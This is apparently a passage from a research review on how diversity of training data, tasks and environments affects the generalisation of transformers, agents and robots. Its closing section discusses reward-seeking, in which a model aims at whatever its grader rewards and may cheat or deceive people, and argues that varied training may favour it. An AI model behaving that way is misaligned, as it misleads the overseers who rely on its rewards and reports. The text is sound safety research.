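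A little variety also seems to help after pretraining. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), adding one other language to English post-training data improved even the English results in 75% of the settings tested. The median gain was 3.4% in mathematics and 0.88% on a task that required calling software tools. Overall, adding languages is most likely to hurt when the model is small, the languages are unrelated or the added text is low-quality.

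### How the best breadth changes with compute

Apple's researchers measured how the best degree of selection changes with compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. They ranked a cleaned web collection by similarity to the ten benchmarks and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of it. The narrowest selection was best at 10^20 operations, 10% was best around 10^22, and their fitted curves favoured 30% from about 10^23. They summarise the trend as

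best percentage to keep ≈ 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations. Ten times more compute therefore raises the best percentage by a factor of about 1.8. None of these models repeated its data, so the shift did not come from running out of good text. It was much more gradual when the researchers trained a model of fixed size for longer, which suggests that the size of the model matters more here than the length of training.

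When good text is scarce, broader selection also helps by reducing repetition. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed a limited amount of high-quality text with abundant ordinary web text. A filter that kept about the best 5% of documents gave the lowest loss on high-quality text at first, but one that kept about 10% did better after roughly 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the 10% selection had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the best 1%, because the model had trained on the smaller set too many times. Still, a scarce collection mixed with fresh general text remained useful for 15 to 20 passes, while the usual advice for a collection used alone is about four.

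How far this trend goes is uncertain. If Apple's formula holds beyond the experiments, keeping the entire collection becomes the best choice at about 4 × 10^25 operations, less than the roughly 5 × 10^26 that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest pretraining runs. But Apple's researchers warn that their formula may fail at such scales, and their collection had already been through basic cleaning. For Common Crawl's raw text, Mohri and colleagues estimate that all 240 trillion tokens in their version of the archive would beat a standard filtered version only at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the largest runs. Two methods of making this estimate agree, but both extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

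The best breadth of training data therefore seems to grow with compute, though it also depends on what the model is for. Even at the largest scale in Apple's main comparison, models trained on text matched to the ten benchmarks did better on those benchmarks than models trained on unfiltered text. Developers have good reason to choose narrow data for a small model with one purpose. If they choose it for a very large model, they discard text that the model could have learned from without doing much worse at its main task.

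## When many tasks force a general method

In most of the experiments so far, broad training data helped mainly by covering more of the test. Variety might also push a model towards a general method, because storing a separate solution for each task takes up more of the network as the number of tasks grows.

Researchers usually study this through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. If a user types three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a language model will usually translate the fourth without being told to. The model may have recognised a task it already knew, or it may have worked out a rule from the examples. Only the ability to work out rules would help with a new task. Researchers can't easily tell which happened in a large language model, because nobody has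 a full list of the tasks in its training data. When they train small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on artificial tasks, they know exactly what the model has seen.

### What learning theory predicts

The idea that many tasks can teach a learner something general is older than language models. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, considered a learner that meets a stream of related tasks, such as recognising one person's face after another. In Baxter's main example, a network with W weights turns each input into k features, which all the tasks share, and a small output layer for each task combines them into an answer. With n tasks, the number of examples needed for each task grows no faster than

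k + W/n

multiplied by factors that depend on the accuracy required. Each task needs enough examples to fit its own output layer, but the tasks split the cost of learning the features. With 10 features and 10,000 weights, the formula gives 10,010 for a single task, 110 for each of 100 tasks and 11 for each of 10,000. The total still rises, from about 10,000 to 110,000, so the saving is only per task. Once the learner has good features, a new task needs a number of examples proportional to k alone. But to be confident that the features will suit new tasks, the learner needs a number of training tasks that grows in proportion to W.

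Baxter describes one such experiment, in which researchers trained a similarity measure on 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

The theory assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, and that the network can represent features that suit most of them. The formula is an upper bound. Extra tasks bring no benefit when there are no shared features to learn, and at most a fall in proportion to 1/n. The formula also concerns average error across tasks, and an average of 2% would allow an error of 20% or more on up to a tenth of them.

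Baxter's formula counts tasks but does not measure how much they differ, because it assumes that the learner gets a random sample of them. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, replaced that assumption with a measure of diversity, ν. Their learner first fits shared features to t tasks with n examples each. It then keeps the features and fits only a task-specific part to m examples of a new task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error on the new task exceeds the best possible error by at most

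(1/ν) · √[(C_H + t·C_F) / (n·t)] + √(C_F / m)

C_H is the complexity of the shared features, and C_F is the complexity of the task-specific part. The first term is the error from imperfect features, and the second is the error from having few examples of the new task. Low diversity makes only the first term larger.

Training tasks have diversity ν if, for any imperfect set of features, the error the features add on the worst new task is at most the average error they add on the training tasks divided by ν, plus a small allowance. With a ν of 0.1, features that add only a little error on the training tasks could add ten times as much on a new one.

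When each task is a weighted sum of features, ν depends on how evenly the tasks use them. Suppose there are two features and every task uses just one, with a weight of 1. If half the tasks use each feature, ν is 0.5, up to a constant. If 99% of the tasks use the first feature, ν falls to 0.01 and the first term becomes 50 times larger. Making up for that would take about 2,500 times as many examples per task. If every task uses the first feature, ν is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, however many tasks there are.

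These results assume that all tasks share the same useful features and input distribution, that the network can represent the true solution, and that training finds the best fit. Contracts and computer code have different input distributions, so the theory cannot give numerical predictions for a language model. But it does explain why many similar tasks may be a poor substitute for a smaller number of different ones.

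Tripuraneni and colleagues' learner also retrains part of itself for each new task, while in-context learning does not change the weights. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) extends the definition of diversity to in-context learning, replacing the shared features with a learning algorithm. In its experiments, transfer worked with a fairly small number of training tasks, and worked better when the new task was close to them. Its analysis also implies that transfer may fail if the new task has a longer prompt than any in training.

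### Storing tasks or learning regression

The founding experiment on this question in transformers is *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers, w. The model saw up to 16 examples, each pairing a random input x with an output y equal to the weighted sum w·x plus noise of variance 0.25, and had to predict the output for each new input. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks at random, trained a transformer only on those tasks, then tested it on new tasks drawn the same way. They varied M from a handful to about a million but kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million.

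The advantage of such a simple problem is that mathematics gives the best possible answer, both for a model that expects only the M training tasks and for one that expects any task at all. The storing predictor is best for the training tasks. It averages the stored tasks, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the noise variance. Ridge regression is best if the task could be any list of numbers drawn from the full distribution. With a single input number and a prior variance of 1, its estimate of the slope is

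Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose training contained just two tasks, with slopes of +1 and −1, and the model now sees one new point, x = 1 and y = 3. The slope +1 misses the point by 2 and the slope −1 misses it by 4, giving squared errors of 4 and 16. With σ² = 0.25, their weights are proportional to exp(−8) and exp(−32), so the slope +1 gets practically all the weight and the storing predictor predicts about 1. Ridge regression predicts 3/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4. With nine more identical points, ridge regression would move to 2.93, while the storing predictor would stay at about 1 because +1 is the closest slope it has stored.

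The storing predictor is more accurate than ridge regression on the training tasks. If the true slope is +1 and noise produces the point (1, 0.5), the storing predictor estimates the slope as 0.96, while ridge regression estimates it as only 0.4. Because training rewards accuracy on the training tasks, one would expect a transformer to end up close to the storing predictor however many tasks it sees.

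With up to about 2^6 (64) tasks, the transformer matched the storing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions became less like the storing predictor's, and at 2^10 (1,024) it did better than the storing predictor on new tasks but worse than ridge regression. At 2^15 (32,768) tasks, it did as well as ridge regression, even on new tasks midway between two training tasks, where the storing predictor did poorly.

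Raventós and colleagues locate the task diversity threshold by varying the amount of training. Below the threshold, training on more examples of the same tasks makes the model more like the storing predictor, and above it, more like ridge regression. The threshold was between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks for the main eight-layer model and between 2^11 and 2^12 for a smaller four-layer model. Above about 2^11.5 (2,900) tasks, the smaller model's learning curves were very similar to those of a model that got a new task every time, even when the smaller model was trained four times as long.

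Coverage does not easily explain this. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a model that relied on having seen something similar would need exponentially more tasks. But the threshold rose only from roughly 2^14 tasks in 8 dimensions to 2^15 in 16 and 2^16 in 32. The researchers also tested whether the transformer might just remember its training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in the storing predictor with a cloud of similar ones and chose the best possible cloud size, but the transformer still did better on new tasks.

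This is good evidence that a transformer can learn a general method from a limited set of tasks. The general method also has a drawback, since above the threshold the model did worse on its training tasks than the predictor that stores those tasks would have.

### Why there is a threshold

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat the model's behaviour as a mixture of storing and generalising, with

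log odds of storing = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the storing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is a penalty for the storing predictor's greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each predictor. They fitted only three numbers (α, γ and an exponent inside ΔK), and the formula almost perfectly predicted the outputs of transformers in three kinds of experiment.

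Early in training, N is small and the simplicity of the general method matters most. As training continues, the storing predictor's better accuracy counts for more, and the model may switch to storing. Additional tasks delay this in two ways, since they make the storing predictor more complex and reduce its advantage in accuracy. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

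If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would make the general method last four times as long.

On this account, the threshold depends partly on how long training lasts. Raventós and colleagues found that with enough tasks, more training only brought the model closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their experiment, models estimated the mix of coloured balls in an urn, and even those trained on many tasks slowly drifted towards storing their training tasks. Wider networks also stored more, which fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that enlarging their small model raised its threshold.

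Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds and traced the parts of the network responsible. Each task was a table giving the probability that any one of ten symbols follows any other. The general method was to look back through the input for earlier occurrences of the current symbol and see what came next. The storing method was to condense the input into a short internal code that identified the table, then retrieve the stored probabilities. Copying this code from one sequence into another made the model predict from the wrong table, which showed that the code controlled the retrieval.

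The two-layer transformer never learned the full general method when trained on fewer than about 94 tasks. Between 94 and about 7,000 tasks, the model learned the general method but would switch to storing the tables if training went on long enough. Above 7,000, the model apparently could not store the tables reliably, so it kept the general method. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because the switch takes longer as the number of tasks approaches it.

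The first threshold depends on how quickly each of the two methods becomes useful, since whichever does so first gets most of the further training. Slowing down only the part of the network that learns the general method roughly doubled the threshold. Supplying the identity of each task, which helps the model memorise, raised it about tenfold. Chance can also determine which method the model learns. The researchers trained 64 models on the same number of tasks, 94, but with different random starting weights. Some learned the general method quickly, and the others had not learned it after 50,000 steps.

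### Many tasks or different tasks

In these experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so none was of a new kind. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that researchers use "task diversity" to mean either the number of tasks of one kind or the number of different kinds, and that theory explains the effects of the first better than those of the second.

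Even tasks of one kind can be close together or far apart. Goddard and colleagues varied this spread in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Their tasks were directions in space, and models learned to handle every direction once training covered those within about 120 degrees of a central one. The threshold was about 135 degrees with noisy examples and in a classification task. It stayed near 120 degrees when the researchers changed the number of dimensions or used 2, 3 or 10 layers.

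A training range of 120 degrees covers 75% of all directions in three dimensions and about 94% in the ten dimensions of the main experiment. Every direction left out is the opposite of one in the training range. The models therefore filled in a gap in otherwise dense training data. Similarly, the image models in Uselis and colleagues' experiments needed to see over three quarters of the combinations before they handled the rest well.

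Still, the models needed a general method to fill the gap. For a direction outside the training range, the best predictor for the training tasks could only choose the nearest direction inside it. Models outperformed this predictor on the most distant directions once the training angle reached 45 degrees, which covers less than 1% of the directions in ten dimensions. Their errors remained well above those of models trained past the transition.

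Narrow training also had a benefit. When the input contained only a few examples, models trained on a range of up to about 90 degrees beat ordinary least squares, a standard general method, on tasks inside that range. Training had fitted these models to a limited set of tasks, which helps when there are few examples to work from.

The researchers then varied the spread and the number of tasks together, training 480 models with 12 different angles and between 4 and 2,048 tasks. The results fell into three regions of what they call a phase diagram:

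| Training tasks | New tasks inside the training range | New tasks far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Poor | Poor |
| Many, but similar | Good | Poor |
| Many and widely spread | Good | Good |

The boundaries between these regions depended on both quantities. When a small number of tasks was spread over a wide range, the model did badly even inside that range, probably because the tasks were too far apart. The region with many similar tasks matters most to someone who wants a narrow model, because a model trained there can handle new problems in its own field and still fail elsewhere.

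Training on a wide spread of tasks does not protect a model against every kind of change. Goddard and colleagues mention other studies in which transformers failed when the new tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks, or when inputs and outputs were related in a different way. Those results agree with Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory, in which a model cannot learn about a feature that none of its training tasks use.

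### When more tasks make things worse

More training tasks can even increase the error on new ones. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on regression tasks, in the limit of many dimensions. The tasks can vary more in some directions than in others, and this pattern can differ between training and testing. The covariance matrix, C, records how much the tasks vary in each direction.

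A simple measure of the mismatch between training and test tasks in d dimensions is

mismatch = trace(C_test · C_train⁻¹) / d

When the two covariances have the same main directions, the mismatch is the average, over directions, of the test variance divided by the training variance. Suppose the training tasks have a variance of 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in a second. If the test tasks follow the same pattern, the mismatch is 1. If they vary only in the second direction, with a variance of 2, it is (0/1.8 + 2/0.2)/2 = 5. If they vary only in the first, again with a variance of 2, it is 0.56, so a test concentrated on the direction that varied most in training can be easier than a test with the same mix as training.

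The measure in the exact formula also accounts for noise and for the limited number of tasks and examples. When the researchers trained an ordinary two-layer transformer and varied the test tasks, that measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the model's error, compared with 0.96 for the simple version above.

The simplified transformer's error fell steadily as the number of training tasks grew when training and test tasks matched well, but when they matched poorly, the error sometimes rose, in some cases throughout the range. A likely reason is that with more tasks the model learns the training distribution more precisely, including which directions it can mostly ignore, and the poorly matched test tasks depend on those directions.

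When there were few training tasks, the model could do better on the test if training concentrated more heavily on the strongest directions than the test did, because learning a few directions well was more useful than learning many badly. The advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew, and too much concentration increased the error. This resembles the previous section's finding that the best breadth of training text grew with compute.

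Diversity therefore helps if it adds the kinds of variation that the new tasks contain. Training on more tasks of the same kind can make a model more specialised, and variety unrelated to the new tasks may not help.

### Do large language models have thresholds?

All the thresholds above come from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. Raventós and colleagues leave open whether their result carries over to language, partly because it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them. The number of tasks in a page of a novel, for example, depends on how a task is defined.

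Among the language experiments described earlier, Apple's work on data selection comes closest to showing a threshold, because scores began to rise only once the data matched more than five benchmarks. This is weak evidence of a switch to a general method, since better coverage could also explain the rise. To find a threshold, researchers would have to vary the number of tasks while keeping their similarity to the test fixed, and check whether extra training on the same tasks made the model better or worse at new ones.

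If large models do have thresholds, a single one for all abilities seems unlikely. In the small experiments, the threshold ranged from about a hundred tasks to tens of thousands, depending on the problem, the size of the network and the length of training. A language model learns many kinds of task at once and might pass a different threshold for each. Its average scores could then rise smoothly even if it learned each method abruptly.

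It is also hard to guess how close today's models are to any threshold. Their training text is much more varied than a set of regression problems, which suggests they are well above the threshold for common kinds of task. But they are also far larger than the networks trained on those problems, and larger networks can store more before they need a general method. For rare kinds of task, today's models may still rely on what they have stored.

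Thresholds would make the effects of a gradual restriction hard to predict. In Raventós and colleagues' main experiment, cutting the number of tasks from about a million to 65,000 would remove 94% of them and still leave the model above the threshold, with its general method intact and able to solve even the removed tasks. A further cut of the same proportion, to about 4,000, would take the model below the threshold, where more training on the remaining tasks makes it more specialised. A developer who saw no effect from small cuts could not conclude that larger cuts would have none. Near the threshold, even two models with identical training data might turn out differently, as in Gibson and colleagues' experiment.

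In the phase diagram, a model trained on many similar tasks stayed specialised, while one trained on the same number of widely spread tasks became general. If large models behave the same way, limiting how different the tasks are, whether they are passages of text or environments for an agent, would keep a model narrow more reliably than limiting how many there are. The limit would have to be strict, because the models in that experiment began to generalise beyond their training range long before their training tasks covered most of the space.

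## Variety of tasks and environments after pretraining

The tasks in ordinary text are hard to count, but developers build post-training from separate tasks and environments that they can count. They can add more of either and test the model on kinds it was not trained on. These experiments are the most direct tests of whether variety makes large models more general, although every language model in them had already been pretrained on a broad collection of text.

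### Instruction tuning and game levels

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a language model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN. They grouped the datasets into clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and tested the model on clusters left out of its training. Scores on these unseen clusters generally rose as they added more clusters to the training data. But in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning lowered scores on unseen clusters. The researchers suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

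*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of training tasks and the number of examples per task separately, using a collection of about 1,600 tasks. Performance on unseen tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, but using more than about 64 examples per task made little difference.

In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) finetuned models on up to 1,836 tasks and found that most of the improvement came from the first 282. They suggested that the later tasks may have been too similar to the earlier ones, or that instruction tuning may mainly teach a model to express what it already knows. If the second explanation is right, much of the breadth that appears after instruction tuning comes from pretraining.

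Game-playing agents that start from scratch avoid this problem. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, 16 simple video games in which a program generates a new layout for every level. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels and much worse on new ones. In some games, closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. The total amount of training stayed the same, so agents with more levels practised each one less. Yet in many games, once there were enough levels, adding more improved the agents' scores even on the training levels.

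### More attempts, more tasks or more environments

Researchers use "environment scaling" to mean several things. The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) sorts these meanings by what the developer adds. It defines an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run. The rules determine which actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task is a goal within those rules, together with a starting situation, any constraints and a test of success. A trajectory is the record of one attempt.

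Suppose an agent is learning to use an online shop. Having it try to buy the same red shoes a thousand more times adds only attempts. Asking it to find tents and lamps as well adds tasks. Moving it to a shop with different buttons, search functions and error messages adds an environment. A new environment usually adds tasks and attempts too, so a fair test of environment variety has to hold the total number of tasks and the amount of training fixed.

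By this definition, Procgen's levels are tasks, because each game's rules stay the same across levels. The agents learned to handle new levels of a game they already knew, which is different from learning to play an unfamiliar game.

Different code does not always make a different environment. For two environments E and E′, Zhang and colleagues define a behavioural distance:

d(E, E′) = the largest value, over all strategies π in a chosen set, of D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

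Here z is the sequence of observations, actions and feedback over a fixed number of steps, P is its probability distribution, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. If the distance is zero, the agent cannot distinguish the two programs with any strategy in the set, so they count as one environment for it.

Some cases are close to the boundary between adding tasks and adding environments. InfiniteWeb generates websites, but Zhang and colleagues classify it as adding tasks because it checks only that the pages and buttons needed for particular tasks work. They classify EnvScaler, which constructs new sets of tools with their own rules, as adding environments. They argue that agents need varied environments to cope with unfamiliar rules, because practicing in a fixed environment mainly makes agents better in that environment.

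### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the most complete test of this argument. They used reinforcement learning to train two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in five environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and in SearchQA the agent answers questions using a search engine. TextCraft is a text game about crafting items, based on Minecraft. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores in simulated rooms, and in BabyAI it follows instructions in a simple grid world.

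Within one environment, training transferred well from easy tasks to hard ones. The 7B model scored 17.4 on WebShop's hard tasks before training and 77.5 after training only on easy ones. Training on the hard tasks raised the score to 81.4, so training on easy tasks gave 94% of the gain from training on hard ones.

The researchers then trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five. The table shows how many points the scores changed. "Elsewhere" is the average change over the other four.

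| Trained in | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, elsewhere | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

On average, the gain in unfamiliar environments was only 7% to 8% of the gain in the training environment. Performance still improved in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and test environment, and declined in the other 12.

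This looks much like the region of Goddard and colleagues' phase diagram where the training tasks are many but similar. The agents kept a little more of their ability outside the training range than Goddard and colleagues' models did, perhaps because they were already general language models.

Similarity between environments explains some of the successful transfer. Training on SearchQA, which requires searching as WebShop does, raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained agent pasted its entire instruction into the shop's search bar, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right product.

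Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect, lowering the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on that list. In WebShop, which has no such list, the agent often failed to produce valid actions. Relying on the list always worked in BabyAI, so training there could not have corrected the habit.

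Transfer also depended on the test environment. Nearly all the agents improved on TextCraft and BabyAI, which require little background knowledge, but transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA was harder. ALFWorld returns the same message, "Nothing happens", for every invalid command, so an agent that gets the format wrong receives no help in correcting it.

Xi and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5-mini, sort the agents' failures into eight types. In WebShop, losing track of the situation accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. Overconfidence, where an agent settled on an answer without checking it, accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often each error occurred overall.

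### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. Training in the second environment hardly reduced performance in the first. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 of an agent trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3.

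Training in a second environment sometimes helped these agents in the three environments they had not seen. Training on WebShop alone had raised the TextCraft score by 7 points, while training on WebShop and then on SearchQA, ALFWorld or BabyAI raised it by 10 to 16 points. But adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, so the earlier training did not remove or prevent the dependence on action lists.

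The order of training also mattered. Training on BabyAI first and SearchQA second gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives very little. It may also have helped that the last environment, SearchQA, had no lists of actions.

Finally, agents trained in all five environments, either one after another or mixed together. Both methods gave good results in every environment, and the order had little effect on the final scores. This is useful for developers, because one small model can learn five quite different environments without much interference. But it is weaker evidence of generality than the results from pairs of environments, because these agents had trained in every environment used to test them. The pair results are limited too, because agents trained in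 two environments got more training than agents trained in one, and two environments is not many.

### Four kinds of coding problem

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-8B Base with reinforcement learning on real programming problems. Performance levelled off early, and increasing the number of problems from 25,000 to 81,000 did not bring a proportional gain. They then ran experiments with the number of problems held fixed.

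They then had a larger language model write new problems for four environments, all based on short programs:

| Environment | What the model gets | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | A description and some examples of inputs and outputs | A program that fits them |
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output |
| Abduction | A program and an output | An input that gives this output |
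| Fuzzing | A program and a test of its behaviour | A valid input that makes the test fail |

One model trained on 20,000 induction problems, and another on 5,000 problems from each of the four environments. On programming tests, the second model did slightly worse when it had one attempt at each problem, but better when it had ten attempts and only one had to succeed. It also did significantly better on two sets of mathematics problems, which neither model had practised during this stage.

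Training on the mixture also led to higher scores on the mathematics tests than training on 25,000 real programming problems, for both Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B Instruct. The comparison with real problems is a weaker test of the effect of the number of environments, because the two sets also differ in who wrote the problems and how hard they are.

The comparison between one and four environments is good evidence that variety of rules can help more than additional problems of one type, but it does not show whether variety itself caused the gain on mathematics. Predicting a program's output requires step-by-step calculation, so it resembles solving a mathematics problem more than writing a program does. A model trained on 20,000 deduction problems alone might have done as well. Many of the induction problems were also easy, and the model trained only on them overfitted to easy tasks, while the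 model trained on four environments did not. Some of the advantage may therefore come from avoiding this flaw in the induction set.

### Changing the software around the agent

A language model acts on a computer through a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools, shows it the results and manages its memory of earlier steps. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the harness and kept the tasks the same. They consider this separate from adding environments, but some of the harnesses change the available actions or the observations, which makes a new environment under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

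Bai and colleagues divided the harness into five components: the system prompt, the tools, the observation format, the handling of earlier context, and the required workflow. They wrote three versions of each, which gives 3^5 = 243 possible harnesses. They chose a small subset for training in which each version of a component appears equally often with each version of every other component.

That condition nearly determines the size of the set. Two components with three versions each have nine possible pairs, so if every pair is to appear λ times, the number of harnesses must be

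N = λ · 3² = 9λ

The Rao bound, a result from the theory of experimental design, also requires N to be at least 1 + 5 · (3 − 1) = 11. The smallest N that meets both conditions is 18, which Bai and colleagues used.

They trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on office-style computer tasks and tested them with 18 other harnesses from the 243. They also tested them with Claude Code, a commercial harness from Anthropic that was not part of the set. These are the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on ClawGym-Bench, a set of new tasks similar to the training tasks:

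| Harnesses in training | Score with unseen harnesses | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 18.1 | 33.9 |
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 |
| 3, covering every version once | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 18, chosen at random | 47.9 | 42.8 |
| 18, balanced | 52.8 | 45.4 |

Moving from one harness to three brought most of the improvement. Training on 18 random harnesses gave slightly worse results than training on three well-chosen ones on the first benchmark, but better results on a second benchmark when the researchers tested the model with unseen harnesses. Training on all 243 harnesses was also worse than training on the balanced 18, even though the full set included the test harnesses.

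The likely reason is that the amount of training was fixed. Each model trained for 300 steps with 16 tasks per step, or 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness. That is about 267 pairings per harness with 18 harnesses, and about 20 with 243. The same trade-off appeared in *Facts in Stats*, where the most diverse data needed the longest training before it helped. A longer run might favour all 243, but Bai and colleagues did not report one.

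Training the 30-billion-parameter model on 18 harnesses, rather than only its usual one, barely changed its score with the usual harness, which went from 59.8 to 59.6. With unseen harnesses, its score rose from 48.1 to 58.6. Bai and colleagues found that the agents improved most at keeping track of progress, following the required procedure and recovering from errors. These skills are useful with almost any harness, so the results suggest that the model learned more than how to use those 18. The experiment shows that a model's way of working can carry over to new harnesses, but the evaluation tasks were all office work, so it doesn't show that the model can do a wider range of tasks.

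### Counting environments in large training runs

Leading developers now train models on far more varied tasks and environments than any of these experiments used. Lambert (2026) says in the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that current reinforcement learning for agents uses about a million environments, and that large runs occupy more than 10,000 processors for weeks. On balance, reinforcement learning now takes more computing power than pretraining. For Beam, a recent model, developers used 6,144 processors for less than four weeks of pretraining, then about 10,500 for four weeks of reinforcement learning with more than 100 million attempts.

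A million environments may contain little variety if developers generate them from a few templates. Most will have nearly the same rules, and many would count only as new tasks by Zhang and colleagues' definition. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly but have done little work on measuring how diverse a set of environments is. It also lists scaling laws for environments among the things the field has yet to establish.

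Zhang and colleagues' behavioural distance could be a starting point, but it is hard to calculate because it requires searching for the strategy that best exposes the difference between two environments. It also treats all differences alike, whereas measures such as G-Vendi capture the variety that matters to a model's learning. A new error message and a new law of physics could both give a large distance, but an agent would probably learn more from the new law.

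### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robot researchers have a practical reason to separate variety from quantity, since a person usually has to guide the robot through every demonstration. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. In their main experiments, a robot arm poured water or put a computer mouse in its place, and they varied the number of environments, objects, and demonstrations for each combination of environment and object.

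The robot's success with new objects in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of training places and objects. More demonstrations in the same place with the same object soon stopped helping, and about 50 per pairing were usually enough. As a check, four people spent one afternoon collecting demonstrations of two other tasks in many different places. The resulting models succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

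That is a strong result for variety, though the variety was of a limited kind. Each model learned one task, such as folding a towel, and was tested on that same task in new places, so even a model that did well could still do only one task.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tested a broader model in *π0.5* (2025) by having a robot do chores, such as putting dishes in a sink or making a bed, in homes that were absent from its training data. The company also trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of homes and other locations, up to about 100. Performance in unfamiliar homes improved with the number of locations, and with about 100 it came close to that of a model trained on data from the test homes themselves.

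Household data from this type of robot made up less than 3% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other sources, including other types of robot and images and text from the web. When the researchers removed the data from other robots, performance fell considerably. Removing the web data mainly hurt the robot's ability to find kinds of object that were not in the robot data. The first result looks like transfer between robots, while the second could simply be coverage, because the web contains pictures of almost every household object.

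Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, found that a wider range of tasks in pretraining helped a robot more than additional demonstrations of each task did. But differences in how people gave the demonstrations, especially in their speed, could make learning harder, because the robot had to imitate several ways of doing the same thing without gaining any new information about the task.

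### Why breadth can spread unwanted traits

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to reward, whether or not the developers intended it. Safety researchers worry about reward-seeking, where a model aims at whatever its grader will reward and treats the task as a means to that end. Such a model may behave well as long as the grader is accurate, but cheat or deceive people when it expects the grader to reward that.

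*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, by measuring the separate training pressures on a trait. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training lasts 2,000 steps. In each environment, the model could learn a trick that works only there, and each step in that environment raises the odds of using the trick by 1%. The model could also learn to work out what the grader rewards. This works everywhere but less well than a good trick, so each step in any environment raises its odds by only 0.5%.

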